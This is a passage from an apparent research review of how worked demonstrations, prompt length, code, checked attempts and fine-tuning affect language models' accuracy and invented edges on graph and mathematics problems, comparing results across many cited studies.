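| Smooth order, second embedding model | 80.4 | 78.3 | 76.8 | 75.1 |
| Sharp turns, second embedding model | 72.7 | 73.9 | 76.3 | 74.5 |

The paper's headline gain of 5.42 points comes from this table, at 64 demonstrations. Most gains were smaller, and the average is about 1.6 points over all 24 comparisons the paper prints for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 14B with the first embedding model. The introduction gives an average of 3.81%, which may also include Qwen3 8B. The evidence that order has some effect is stronger, because the smooth order beat the one with sharp turns in all sixteen comparisons on mathematics.

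The table also shows a decline that Chung and colleagues don't discuss. With the second embedding model's smooth order, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell at every step, from 80.4% with 16 demonstrations to 75.1% with 128. This 5.3-point drop is probably too large to be chance. Accuracy was flat in the original order, so a poor arrangement of the first 16 demonstrations had hidden the decline. The smooth order's advantage over the sharp one also shrank, from 7.7 points to 0.6, though one would expect it to grow if order mattered more with more demonstrations.

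### Gains and losses in reasoning models

Wang and colleagues compared one to three demonstrations with none, while Chung and colleagues' tables compare 128 with 16. Both results could hold for the same model if a few demonstrations lowered its accuracy and a hundred more raised it again. Neither study covers the range between 3 and 16, so they don't show whether accuracy recovers in this way, or whether it would ever return to the zero-shot score.

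The choice of demonstrations probably explains part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues retrieved the problems closest in meaning to each question, which was the worst choice in Chung and colleagues' tests. However, those tests compared similar demonstrations with other demonstrations, not with a zero-shot prompt. Less similar demonstrations might have reduced the losses on AIME without removing them.

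The solutions also differed in length. Chung and colleagues fitted 128 geometry solutions into a prompt of at most 131,000 tokens, an average of at most about 1,000 tokens each. The R1 solutions for AIME averaged nearly 7,000 tokens, so only about 19 would fit in the same space. The fruit demonstrations take roughly 250 tokens each, so all 32 are only slightly longer than one R1 solution. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 behaves erratically, and sometimes writes nonsense, when its input or its reasoning gets too long. But R1 was among the models that improved as Chung and colleagues added demonstrations, so a long prompt doesn't always make it perform worse.

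The content of the long solutions may matter more. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* also found that R1 readily follows the prompt when it contradicts what R1 learned in training. Such a model could also readily adopt a rule from a demonstration, as happened in the problem about chairs. A MATH solution has only a few steps, whereas thousands of tokens of R1's reasoning contain many more rules and intermediate results to adopt.

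It remains unclear why the models distilled from R1 lost accuracy. By Chung and colleagues' principle, these models should have found R1's solutions among the easiest demonstrations to understand. The studies also do not show how much of the difference came from AIME being harder than MATH.

### Declines with hundreds of demonstrations

Honda and colleagues tested up to 400 demonstrations. They split MATH500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, using 400 problems with worked solutions in the prompt and the other 100 as test problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 86.3% with 8 demonstrations and 82.3% with all 400. GPT-4.1's accuracy also fell, and its outputs contained more formatting errors with the longer prompt. Honda and colleagues suggest that the prompt's length distracted the model from the required format.

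With 100 test problems, a drop of four points is four problems. The scores are averages over three runs, which reduces the noise from the choice and order of demonstrations, but all three runs used the same 100 problems. Gemini's score rose from 94.5% to 95.1% on GSM8K and, with 250 demonstrations, fell from 57.1% to 56.7% on GPQA. The results are good evidence that hundreds of demonstrations didn't help these models on academic questions, and weaker evidence that they lowered accuracy.

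On eight tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, GPT-4.1's average accuracy did rise, from 87.1% with 8 demonstrations to 91.0% with 100 or 150. However, Honda and colleagues had picked these tasks because more demonstrations helped in a trial run, so the average overstates the benefit for puzzles in general.

Honda and colleagues mainly propose replacing the demonstrations with a cheat sheet. GPT-4.1 processes all the demonstrations once and summarizes the points that are difficult for it. Later prompts contain only this summary and two demonstrations to show the format. On the eight puzzles, this method scored 90.0% with about 2,000 tokens per prompt instead of 42,000. On MATH500, Gemini scored 88.0% with a cheat sheet, slightly more than with 8 demonstrations. As with Insight-to-Solve, the model receives the lessons without most of the solutions, and a person can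 correct the lessons. On a task about ambiguous pronouns, they deleted advice to use world knowledge and told the model not to rely on it, which raised accuracy from 87.0% to 89.7%.

Computer code gives a larger test with an objective check, since a program either works or doesn't. *When Many-Shot Prompting Fails* (2025) covers more than 90,000 translations between programming languages by Google's Gemini models. The share of working programs peaked at between 5 and 25 demonstrations, and substantially larger numbers often lowered it. Measures of how closely the text resembled a reference translation sometimes kept improving slightly, so those measures alone would not have shown the decline.

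The sharpest reported drop is on a task close to a graph problem. In *I Tested 12 LLMs With Few-Shot Examples*, the developer Shuntaro Okuma asked models to plan delivery routes with time windows and fuel costs. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93% with zero or one demonstration, 43% with two, 53% with four and 30% with eight. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, stayed near 90% throughout.

These figures are weak evidence. A language model graded the routes, and each configuration had only three trials. In an earlier post by Okuma, *When More Examples Make Your LLM Worse*, the same model scored 33% on route planning with no demonstrations, 64% with four and 33% with eight. The score without demonstrations differed by 60 points between the two experiments, nearly as much as the drop that Okuma attributes to demonstrations. In the later experiment, Okuma also chose demonstrations by how much their wording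 overlapped with the question's. In the earlier one, GPT-OSS 120B fell to 35% with two demonstrations chosen this way but stayed above 50% with a fixed, hand-picked set.

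## Explanations for the decline, and how to tell them apart

Accuracy can rise and then fall as demonstrations are added, even if each one gives the model useful information. In an invented example, the information in *k* demonstrations adds 20(1 − 0.5^*k*) percentage points to a model's accuracy, but each demonstration also lowers it by 3 points.

| Demonstrations | Gain | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
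| 1 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 12 | 6.75 |

Accuracy peaks at two demonstrations because the third adds only 2.5 points, less than the 3-point penalty for including it. With seven, the model would do worse than with none. If the penalty were 1 point per demonstration, four would be best, and if it were 12, even the first would lower accuracy.

These numbers are hypothetical, but they show that the same mechanism could produce a late decline, like the one Tang and colleagues mention for GraphArena, or an immediate loss, like the one on AIME. Identifying the cause therefore requires evidence beyond the shape of the curve about why the gain levels off and what harm the added examples do.

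### Why the gain levels off

The simplest explanation is that a model only has to work out the task once. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) turns this idea into a mathematical theory. In one example, a prompt pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the USA. Tokyo and Paris are each their country's capital and largest city, so the answer could be Washington or New York. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul shows that the task is to name the largest city. A graph demonstration can be ambiguous in the same way if only one path joins the two nodes, because the solution fits both "find a path" and "find the shortest path".

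For worked solutions, the upper bound on the error is a sum with one term for each step. A term is small if the model learned that kind of step in training and the demonstrations make clear which kind it is. Written steps should therefore help when they split a task into kinds of steps the model learned in training.

Tong and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.2 3B on six-digit additions and then giving it seven-digit ones. Some demonstrations split off the last digit, as in 1,234,561 = 1,234,560 + 1, and the model had practised every step that followed. Others split off the leading million, which it had not practised. The model did worse with the unfamiliar steps than with no steps, and it got worse as the number of demonstrations grew towards five.

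The unfamiliar steps probably lowered accuracy because of their form. Tong and colleagues say these steps still require seven-digit addition, but the printed example needs only 1,000,000 + 1,000,000 and a six-digit sum, so the steps were hardly more difficult. A correct search trace in a layout that a model has rarely seen could also lower accuracy on a graph problem.

The theory also covers the prompt template, meaning the instructions and notation around the demonstrations. With *N* demonstrations, the probability that the model gives to an answer differs from the probability it would give if it knew the task by at most

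*β*e^(−*αN*),

where *α* and *β* are positive constants. If e^(−*α*) were one half, each new demonstration would halve the limit, just as each one halves the remaining gain in the invented example. Even a wrong instruction loses its influence, provided it is always wrong in the same way. If every demonstration writes × but gives the sum, a model can learn that × means addition. The exception is a prompt in which each demonstration comes with a different wrong instruction. In a test with randomly chosen operators, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters became more sensitive to the operators as the number of demonstrations rose to 50.

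These bounds don't predict a decline. They are upper limits on the error, so accuracy doesn't have to rise at every step as they fall. The exponential result applies only when *N* is "sufficiently large", and three or four demonstrations may not be enough. It also describes an ideal predictor that uses all the evidence in a prompt correctly, however long the prompt is. A separate term covers the difference between this predictor and a real model, but the theory doesn't specify how that term changes as demonstrations are added.

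In one of their own experiments, which asked for the name of the person associated with a company, the larger of two Qwen models scored 94.0% with two clear demonstrations, 93.1% with four and 84.5% with eight. The drop is about three times its standard error over five runs. Each demonstration was only a company and a name, so the prompts stayed short and length is an unlikely cause. The smaller model improved from 90.8% to 99.0%.

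Another theory does allow for a loss of accuracy. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) proves a theorem about "early ascent", an initial rise in error as demonstrations are added, for a simplified model. The first demonstrations lead the model to the closest task it learned in training. If that task gives worse answers than the model's guess without demonstrations, then some number of demonstrations must produce more error than none, though the theorem doesn't specify that number.

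Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, found that performance fell and then partly recovered as they added demonstrations. When Llama 3.3 70B sorted 200 news articles into four categories, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels, was 0.907 with no demonstrations, 0.635 with two and 0.785 with five. Fewer than four demonstrations can't cover four categories, so the model may have treated the missing ones as unavailable. A graph prompt whose only two demonstrations both have the answer "yes" could mislead a model in the same way.

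### A longer prompt

Every demonstration lengthens the prompt, and length alone can lower accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put up to 30,000 tokens of blank space before a problem, where demonstrations would normally go. Accuracy fell by up to 20% for Llama 3.1 8B and 17% for Mistral 7B.

They also put padding between the facts and the question and prevented the models from attending to it. On GSM8K, Llama's accuracy fell by 1.7 points with 3,750 tokens of this padding, 4.3 with 15,000 and 19.6 with 30,000. When Llama had to find three numbers in a list of fifty and add them, which is closer to looking up edges in a graph, its accuracy fell by 11 points with 3,750 tokens. Stronger models lost less accuracy. GPT-4o got all of those sums right with 30,000 tokens of blank space.

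A worked solution for a five-node graph takes a few hundred tokens, so four of them might add one or two thousand. That could lower the accuracy of a model like Llama 3.1 8B by a few points on a task that depends on look-ups. Length is a more plausible cause of large losses when each demonstration is a 7,000-token solution by DeepSeek-R1. Researchers often blame length without testing it. *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) found that accuracy on algebra problems levelled off at about ten demonstrations and mostly declined beyond fifty. It gave the longer prompt as a likely reason.

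### Graph facts that lie far apart

Length might matter because it separates facts that a model has to combine. Firooz, Sanjabi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Lost-in-Distance* by asking GPT-4 and two Llama 3 models how many neighbours two nodes have in common. Each random graph had 1,000 nodes and a 10% chance of an edge between any pair, so each node had about 100 neighbours and two nodes shared about ten. The prompt listed the first node's edges and then the second's, with the shared neighbours grouped at the beginning, middle or end of each list.

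The models did best when the shared neighbours came at the end of the first list and the beginning of the second, so that the two groups were almost next to each other. Moving the second group to the end of its list cut accuracy by up to half. This pattern appeared with all three encodings tested.

Accuracy depended on the groups' positions in the prompt as well as the distance between them, because language models tend to overlook facts in the middle. In one case, Firooz and colleagues kept the first group at the very beginning of the prompt and moved the second from the end to the middle. Accuracy fell from 40% to 20%, even though the groups were closer together.

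They separated the two effects with the formula

*F*(*p*₁, *p*₂) = *γ* *G*(*p*₁) *G*(*p*₂) *H*(*d*).

Here *F* is the accuracy when the two groups are at positions *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *G* is the accuracy at finding a single edge at a given position. *H* is the effect of the distance *d* between the groups, and *γ* is a constant. With the incident encoding, including *H* reduced the typical prediction error on held-out questions from 27.1 points to 14.5. Some improvement was expected because *H* has a separate value for each of five distances and there were only nine combinations of positions to fit, so the direct comparisons are better evidence that distance matters.

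Firooz and colleagues did not vary the number of demonstrations, and their result can't directly explain the decline, because demonstrations placed before a graph don't move its edges further apart. The result helps explain why larger graphs are harder, since their edge lists are longer. Demonstrations could still contribute indirectly by encouraging a model to write long solutions, whose later steps are far from the edge list. Repeating the relevant edges at each step might prevent this, as restating the positions of the blocks did in Blocksworld.

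### Random text in place of demonstrations

Replacing the demonstrations with random text of equal length can separate the effect of length from that of content. Ovcharov (2026) did this in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* with twelve open models on two classification tasks in Ukrainian, sorting news articles and predicting court case outcomes.

Ovcharov did not measure accuracy with the random text. The control measured how far the added text moved a model's hidden state, the numbers inside the network from which it computes the next token. If **h** is the hidden state without added text and **h′** the hidden state with it, the shift is

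1 − cos(**h**, **h′**).

For Llama 3.3 70B, demonstrations caused a shift of 0.319 and random text caused a shift of 0.252. Ovcharov attributes 0.252 of the demonstrations' shift (79%) to their length and the remaining 0.067 to their content.

The paper's abstract attributes 40–79% of the decline to length, but in the table of results only three of the twelve models fall in that range. For the others, the share is between 11% and 33%. Ovcharov acknowledges that random text also differs from demonstrations in vocabulary and grammar, so even these shares may include effects other than length.

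On the news task, models with a larger shift due to content tended to gain more from demonstrations. The correlation was 0.65 across ten models and 0.50 without the model that influenced it most. This is modest evidence against the idea that demonstrations do harm by pushing the hidden state away from the right answer.

The main evidence that demonstrations harmed a model comes from a different test. On the 204 news articles, Llama 3.3 70B got 119 right (58.3%) without demonstrations and 114 (55.9%) with them. When Ovcharov blocked the last token's attention to the demonstrations, it got 121 right (59.3%). This gain of seven articles, or 3.4 points, could be chance. If blocking attention switched even a tenth of the answers between right and wrong, the gain would have to reach 4.3 points to be statistically significant. The original drop of five articles could also be chance. Ovcharov ran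 this test on only one model, with its weights compressed to four bits each, and notes that the compression might be responsible.

### Demonstrations that conflict with the question

A model can also lose track of which problem it is supposed to solve. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a case of this on 200 problems from MATH. Ministral 3 8B scored 87.5% with zero-shot chain of thought. The researchers then gave the model worked solutions that were either chosen at random or retrieved for their similarity to the question. The retrieved solutions came from harder problems and were about three times as long.

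| Demonstrations | Prompt length, tokens | Accuracy, % | Wrong answers that matched a demonstration's, % of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three random | 3,859 | 68.1 | 15.1 |
| One retrieved | 3,807 | 68.5 | 14.9 |
| Three retrieved | 11,112 | 26.5 | 64.3 |

When the prompts were equally long, one retrieved solution did as well as three random ones. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that prompt length contributed to the drop in accuracy with three retrieved solutions. The table suggests a more specific failure. With three retrieved solutions, the model gave the answer to a demonstration's problem in nearly two-thirds of cases (last column). Excluding such cases, it was right 80% of the time with one retrieved solution and 74% with three. Most of the 42-point drop therefore came from answering the wrong question, although the longer prompt may have made that mistake more likely.

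In their most controlled test, Zhang and colleagues used a rewritten version of each problem, with its solution, as the demonstration. A single copy raised accuracy substantially. Repeating it helped at first, but with enough copies accuracy fell below the score with no demonstrations. They conclude that length alone can cause a decline. However, they had removed pairs in which the original and rewritten problems had the same answer, so a model that copied the demonstration's answer would be wrong. Each repetition lengthened the prompt and made that answer more prominent, so the test doesn't separate the effect of length from that of copying.

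Graph prompts make this kind of confusion easy. Many benchmarks number the nodes from 0, so a prompt with four demonstrations plus the question can contain five graphs, each with a node 2 that has different neighbours. Taking an edge from the wrong graph would be the same kind of error as copying the rule in the chair problem that Wang and colleagues describe.

### Demonstrations of the wrong size or form

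A demonstration can mislead without contradicting anything in the question. If four five-node demonstrations all end in a path of two edges, a model may learn to predict short paths. On a thirty-node graph, it might then stop searching too early or invent an edge to complete the path. The first demonstration would still teach the answer format, but later ones would mainly reinforce the bias toward short paths, so accuracy could rise at first and then fall as demonstrations are added.

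The evidence for this is indirect, because accumulated mistakes could also explain why accuracy falls on taller Blocksworld stacks. Larger demonstrations may not help, since harder ones lowered accuracy on NLGraph's cycle problems.

### An experiment to separate the causes

None of the graph experiments described so far can separate these causes. Sometimes the task makes this difficult. *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), a test of reading data from physics experiments, could not vary the number of examples independently of prompt length, because the examples took up around 100,000 tokens. Graph examples, however, are short enough to pad, and a program can generate as many problems as needed.

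A suitable task would be finding the shortest path in random graphs of 10 and 30 nodes, using a full breadth-first trace as the worked solution. The zero-shot prompt should state the answer format exactly, so that the first demonstration doesn't get credit for explaining it. Every model would then answer the same questions with one, two, three, four and eight demonstrations, in five versions:

- different demonstrations, with graphs the same size as the question's
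- one demonstration, repeated
- one demonstration, plus random text as long as the repetitions
- different demonstrations with five-node graphs, padded to the same length
- different demonstrations, with node names that don't appear in the question

The random text should contain no node names, or it would introduce the same conflict as a real demonstration. A version with blank space would show whether random words are themselves distracting. Each version also needs several sets of demonstrations in several orders.

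The grader should score feasibility separately from accuracy and put missing answers in their own category. Dwivedi and Soni found that correcting their grading script raised Llama 3.3 70B's scores by up to 206%. The grader should also record whether each invented edge appears in one of the demonstrations' graphs. Some will match by chance, and comparing the same answer with demonstrations from another prompt would show how many to expect.

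| Explanation | Where accuracy should fall | Errors that should increase |
|---|---|---|
| Longer prompt | in all versions, by about the same amount at equal length, including with random text | overlooked and invented edges, with no special link to the demonstrations |
| Conflict with the question | with repeated or different demonstrations, much less with random text or new node names | edges and answers taken from a demonstration |
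| Wrong size | mainly with five-node demonstrations, on 30-node graphs | searches that stop early, paths completed with an invented edge |
| Poor choice or order | with some sets or orders, but not on average | no particular kind |
| Formatting | in any version | missing answers, with no loss of feasibility among the rest |

Comparing repeated demonstrations with different ones would also test why the gain levels off. If a model learns everything it can use from one demonstration, three different ones should do no better than three copies of the same one. If the different ones do better, the model is still learning from the second and third.

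The experiment would need more questions than most benchmarks have for a single task. To show that demonstrations do more harm than random text, researchers have to compare two declines, each with its own margin of error. If a fifth of the answers switch between right and wrong in each comparison, each decline has a standard error of about 1.4 points with 1,000 questions. If the errors are roughly independent, the difference between the declines has a standard error of 2.0 points, so it would have to reach 3.9 points to be significant. With 4,000 questions, a difference of 2 points would be enough.

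The causes may also work together, as a long prompt could make it harder for a model to keep the question's graph separate from the demonstrations' graphs. To test this, researchers could keep three demonstrations fixed and add increasing amounts of random text between them and the question. If the share of answers with edges from those graphs increased, length would be making the conflict worse.

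## Fine-tuning, code and checked attempts on graph problems

On GraphArena, Tang and colleagues tested three ways to make answers more reliable without changing the worked examples in the prompt. They asked models to write programs, gave one model several attempts at each problem, and fine-tuned small models on solved problems. Each remedy lowered the hallucination rate in most tests, but sometimes only because a model stopped giving usable answers.

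### Programs in place of answers

A model can write a program that contains the graph's edges and a search method, instead of tracing the graph itself. A computer runs the program, and the output becomes the answer. A correct breadth-first search follows only the edges it is given, so the remaining risks are that the model copies the edges wrongly or writes a faulty program.

The table shows the results without and with code. Missing answers are whatever remains after subtracting the feasible and hallucinatory ones from 100%.

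| Without → with code, % | Correct | Feasible | Hallucinatory | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, polynomial-time, large | 24.7 → 38.0 | 37.9 → 44.6 | 61.1 → 31.4 | 1.0 → 24.0 |
| DeepSeek, NP-complete, large | 3.1 → 3.5 | 40.9 → 23.4 | 58.1 → 37.5 | 1.0 → 39.1 |
| GPT-4o, polynomial-time, small | 76.9 → 62.7 | 84.6 → 71.7 | 13.4 → 18.9 | 2.0 → 9.4 |
| GPT-4o, polynomial-time, large | 43.5 → 51.1 | 58.9 → 62.0 | 37.3 → 23.0 | 3.8 → 15.0 |
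| GPT-4o, NP-complete, large | 6.3 → 7.9 | 53.4 → 46.8 | 43.6 → 35.4 | 3.0 → 17.8 |

In the first row, DeepSeek's hallucination rate fell by about 30 points, which Tang and colleagues cite as evidence that code works. But feasibility rose by only 6.7 points, because most of the hallucinations were replaced by missing answers rather than feasible ones. The share of missing answers rose by about 23 points, so DeepSeek gave no usable answer to about a quarter of the problems.

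On the large NP-complete problems, the hallucination rate fell by 20.6 points, but the share of feasible answers also dropped, from 40.9% to 23.4%. Counting only the problems that got an answer, 62% of DeepSeek's answers on the polynomial-time problems were hallucinatory without code and 41% with it. On the NP-complete problems, the share rose from 59% to 62% with code.

A missing answer does have one advantage over an invented one, which is that the user notices it.

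The DeepSeek comparison also changed the model, because the code came from DeepSeek-Coder, a related model specialised in programming. GPT-4o allows a cleaner comparison. With code, its accuracy rose by 7.6 points on large polynomial-time problems and fell by 14.2 points on small ones. Tang and colleagues attribute the drop to errors in copying the graph from the text and in writing the program.

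Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning*, separated extracting the graph from designing the algorithm. A model first restates the problem without the graph and sets a format for the input, then writes a text-matching pattern to extract the edges. A model designs an algorithm without seeing the graph, and GPT-4o mini turns the design into code. The method scored 97.5% on GraphArena, compared with 35.1% for GPT-4o mini answering directly.

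The same program can work for every problem of one type, so a high score on GraphArena requires only about ten good programs, most of them for textbook problems. Part of the gain may also come from a stronger model, because Hu and colleagues recommend a reasoning model for the design step. The method still uses demonstrations to show the model how to restate the problem.

Newer models write this kind of code reliably. Zhang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with GraphArena's, tested GPT-5 mini on graphs of 121 to 160 nodes. One task was to find the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the lowest total weight that keeps a graph connected. The model solved none of these problems by reasoning in text and all of them with code.

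### Several attempts and a checker

Tang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini more than one attempt at large Component, Diameter and Maximum Independent Set problems. In the parallel version, the model wrote up to 16 answers and a checker picked the best. In the sequential version, it tried up to five times, with its earlier answers and the checker's results as hints. Hallucinations fell significantly, but accuracy improved mainly on Component, the simplest of these tasks. The paper plots these results without a table of values.

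Simple probability explains most of this. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

GraphArena's other results give rough values of *p* for Maximum Independent Set. GPT-4o mini, with one attempt at each large problem, matched or beat a random feasible answer 44.2% of the time. If infeasible answers count as losses, at least 44.2% of its answers were feasible. It tied with a greedy algorithm, which takes the best-looking node at each step, on 1.8% of problems and never beat it. A correct answer can't be worse than the greedy one, so at most 1.8% of its answers were correct.

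With those values, four independent attempts would include a feasible answer at least 90% of the time, but even sixteen would include a correct one at most 25% of the time. Attempts by the same model tend to resemble one another, so the true gains were probably smaller.

The checker needs the graph in a form that a program can read, and a program with that input could solve the polynomial-time problems outright. For Diameter, the checker has to run a breadth-first search to confirm that no shorter path joins the two ends, and running that search from every node would give the diameter itself. Checked attempts make more sense for NP-complete problems, which have no known polynomial-time algorithm. For these problems, checked attempts mainly turn invented answers into feasible ones.

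### Fine-tuning on answers

Fine-tuning trains a model further on solved examples of a task, so the examples take up no space in the prompt. Tang and colleagues used 10,000 additional GraphArena problems, each with its correct path or set of nodes.

| Qwen2 7B, before → after, % | Correct | Feasible | Hallucinatory | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial-time, small | 20.4 → 84.3 | 33.6 → 90.6 | 62.9 → 9.4 | 3.5 → 0.0 |
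| Polynomial-time, large | 9.7 → 42.0 | 17.8 → 59.7 | 73.4 → 39.5 | 8.8 → 0.8 |
| NP-complete, small | 21.5 → 39.5 | 65.0 → 57.6 | 33.6 → 15.0 | 1.4 → 27.4 |
| NP-complete, large | 1.5 → 6.2 | 29.8 → 26.8 | 68.2 → 50.5 | 2.0 → 22.7 |

On the small polynomial-time problems, the fine-tuned model slightly outscored even Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hallucinations fell and feasible answers rose by similar amounts, so the improvement was real. On the NP-complete problems, the fall in hallucinations again came with a rise in missing answers. Fewer answers were feasible, but more were optimal, so accuracy still rose.

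Tang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, but the printed results contain an error. The model's scores after training are identical for large polynomial-time problems and small NP-complete problems.

The training problems covered the same ten tasks as the test and came from the same networks. The results therefore show that Qwen2 learned GraphArena's tasks, but not that it learned to search graphs in general.

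### Fine-tuning on written steps

Training on worked solutions might teach a more general skill. In *GraphWiz*, Chen, Tang and Li (2024) trained models on 72,785 written solutions to problems from nine tasks. GPT-4 wrote the first batch with two demonstrations to guide it, and a fine-tuned model wrote more. The researchers kept solutions that ended in the right answer. In a second stage, they trained the models to favour correct solutions over similar incorrect ones.

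The best version averaged 65.0% on new problems from the nine tasks, compared with 43.8% for GPT-4 with two demonstrations. The same underlying model, Llama 2 7B, scored 44.8% when trained on answers alone. But more solutions didn't always help. For a version built on Mistral 7B, accuracy at finding the heaviest triangle in a graph fell from 47.00% to 38.75% as the ratio of solutions to problems rose from one to five. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted, meaning it learned details of the training solutions that don't apply elsewhere.

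On GraphArena's small problems, GraphWiz scored between 0.2% and 1.2%. Tang and colleagues attribute this to tasks and a graph encoding that differ from those in its training. Hu and colleagues measured 2.4% for a larger version and saw it apply solution templates from its training to problems they didn't fit. Both explanations suggest that the training was narrow. It included shortest-path problems, but with numbered nodes and weighted edges, whereas GraphArena names its nodes and describes their relationships in sentences. Answers in the wrong format may also explain some of the near-zero score.

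In *Less is More*, Shirai, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) got much better transfer from 12,000 solutions written by a program. Selecting GPT-4's solutions by their final answers can let through faulty steps, especially on yes-or-no questions, whereas a program that runs the search writes every step correctly. Each breadth-first search solution was a complete trace, like those in GraphOmni's better demonstrations.

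The model was Phi-4-mini, with 4 billion parameters. It learned to count nodes, count a node's edges, and use depth-first or breadth-first search to decide whether one node can reach another. The training graphs had 20 to 100 nodes. The "learned prompt" in the table is a set of trained numerical vectors that the model takes as input along with the question. Fine-tuning here means training a small set of extra weights.

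| Reachability by depth-first search, % correct | Three demonstrations | Learned prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–100 nodes | 38.2 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| 140–160 nodes | 34.0 | 97.0 | 99.2 |
| Rings of 20–120 nodes | not reported | 92.7 | 99.8 |

The scores with demonstrations are below the 50% that guessing would give, so many responses probably had no usable answer, which exaggerates the gap. The ring test is more convincing. Each graph was either one large ring or two smaller ones, and the model had to say whether two nodes were connected. Every node in a ring has the same number of edges, so the model couldn't use the mention-counting shortcut suspected on NLGraph. On a ring of 200 nodes, which required 100 steps, the fine-tuned model still scored 88%, although three quarters of its training solutions had 19 steps or fewer. On larger rings, accuracy eventually fell towards chance.

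The learned prompt left the model's weights unchanged, so Phi-4-mini could already carry out these searches with the right input. Its failure with three demonstrations was therefore not due to a limit on what the network could compute. But the learned vectors don't correspond to words, so nobody could type them into a prompt.

On the new task of deciding whether a node lay on a cycle, the fine-tuned model scored 34.8%, while the model without fine-tuning scored 52.6% when given three demonstrations. The fine-tuned model often searched correctly but kept going after returning to the starting node. Thirty more solved problems per task raised its score to 99.4%. A model given the same problems without the earlier training scored only 78.0%, so part of the procedure carried over to the new task.

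### Rewards for correct answers

Reinforcement learning doesn't need written solutions. In Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *G1*, a Qwen2.5 model attempted each training problem several times and a program scored every attempt. Training then made attempts with above-average scores more likely. Attempt *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, counts in proportion to

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

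For a Hamilton path, the program checks that every edge exists, so a path with an invented edge gets no reward. The checker is used during training rather than on each finished answer. If all the attempts fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Guo and colleagues therefore found it useful to fine-tune the model briefly before training it on the hardest tasks.

Over 50 tasks on graphs of 5 to 35 nodes, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 32.1% to 66.2%, slightly above the 64.9% of OpenAI's o3-mini. It scored 95.1% on the easiest group of tasks and 23.6% on the hardest. Fine-tuning on answers alone reached 51.8%, and fine-tuning on worked solutions reached 51.3%. This doesn't show that worked steps are useless, because there were only about 4,500 worked solutions, while the training set had 100,000 problems with answers.

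Guo and colleagues also report gains on GraphArena, where GraphWiz had failed. But seven of GraphArena's ten tasks have close equivalents among the 50 tasks, so the gains mainly show transfer to new graphs and wording.

Changing how the network receives the graph may be a less resource-intensive alternative. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) describes a model that receives both text and information about each node's position in the graph. After ordinary fine-tuning, it roughly matched Guo and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model on a subset of the same tasks. A plain Qwen model with the same fine-tuning reached about half that level.

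### Edges that reasoning models invent

Reasoning models also learn from rewards for correct answers, and the best make few mistakes on small graphs. In *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, Alex Heyman and Joel Zylberberg asked models to colour eight-node graphs with four colours. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini made two errors in 5,000 attempts, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 10% of the colourable graphs wrong.

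DeepSeek-R1 wrongly declared 39 graphs with numbered nodes impossible to colour. In 33 of those cases, the answer would have been right if the edges it invented had existed. The same was true of only 17 of 143 such errors by Grok 3 Mini at its low setting, so invented edges don't explain every model's mistakes.

The models most often invented the edge between the two highest-numbered nodes, 6 and 7. Heyman and Zylberberg then built colourable graphs that lacked this edge and would become uncolourable if it were added. Nearly all the models made more errors on these graphs than on other colourable graphs with similar numbers of edges. This is strong evidence that the invented edges caused the errors, because it relies on the models' final answers rather than their stated reasoning.

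None of these prompts contained demonstrations, and each described a single small graph, so neither confusion with a demonstration's graph nor a long prompt can be the only cause of invented edges.

### Reasoning models on larger graphs

Zhang and colleagues tested reasoning models on nine tasks with graphs of 8 to 160 nodes. When scored on the most common of several answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 45% accuracy on graphs of 81 to 120 nodes and 36% on graphs of 121 to 160. Most models scored below 50% on the largest graphs.

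The models usually chose a suitable algorithm. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to label the problems in Qwen3 32B's wrong answers to search tasks, and people reviewed a sample. Mistakes in carrying out an algorithm made up 35.3% of the problems, errors in recalling the graph more than 21%, and poor choices of algorithm only 5.5%. Another 37.7% were repetition, which wastes space but isn't necessarily a mistake.

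The researchers lengthened the node names but kept the graphs the same, to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. On the heaviest-triangle task, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 100% with 4,000-token prompts to 22% with 64,000-token prompts. Length alone lowered accuracy here too, although these prompts were far longer than four small graph demonstrations.

Reasoning models often check their own work, but in most cases fewer than 30% of the checks found an earlier mistake. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these checks are largely ineffective. However, the low rate could partly mean that most of the steps were right, since checking a correct step can't reveal a mistake.

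In the most recent study, *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) tested eight models from the GPT-5.6, Gemini 3 and Qwen3.5 families. In most tests, the prompt was about 200,000 tokens long and mixed the reference lists of scientific papers with other material, such as computer code or essays. The models had to work out which papers a chain of citations connects.

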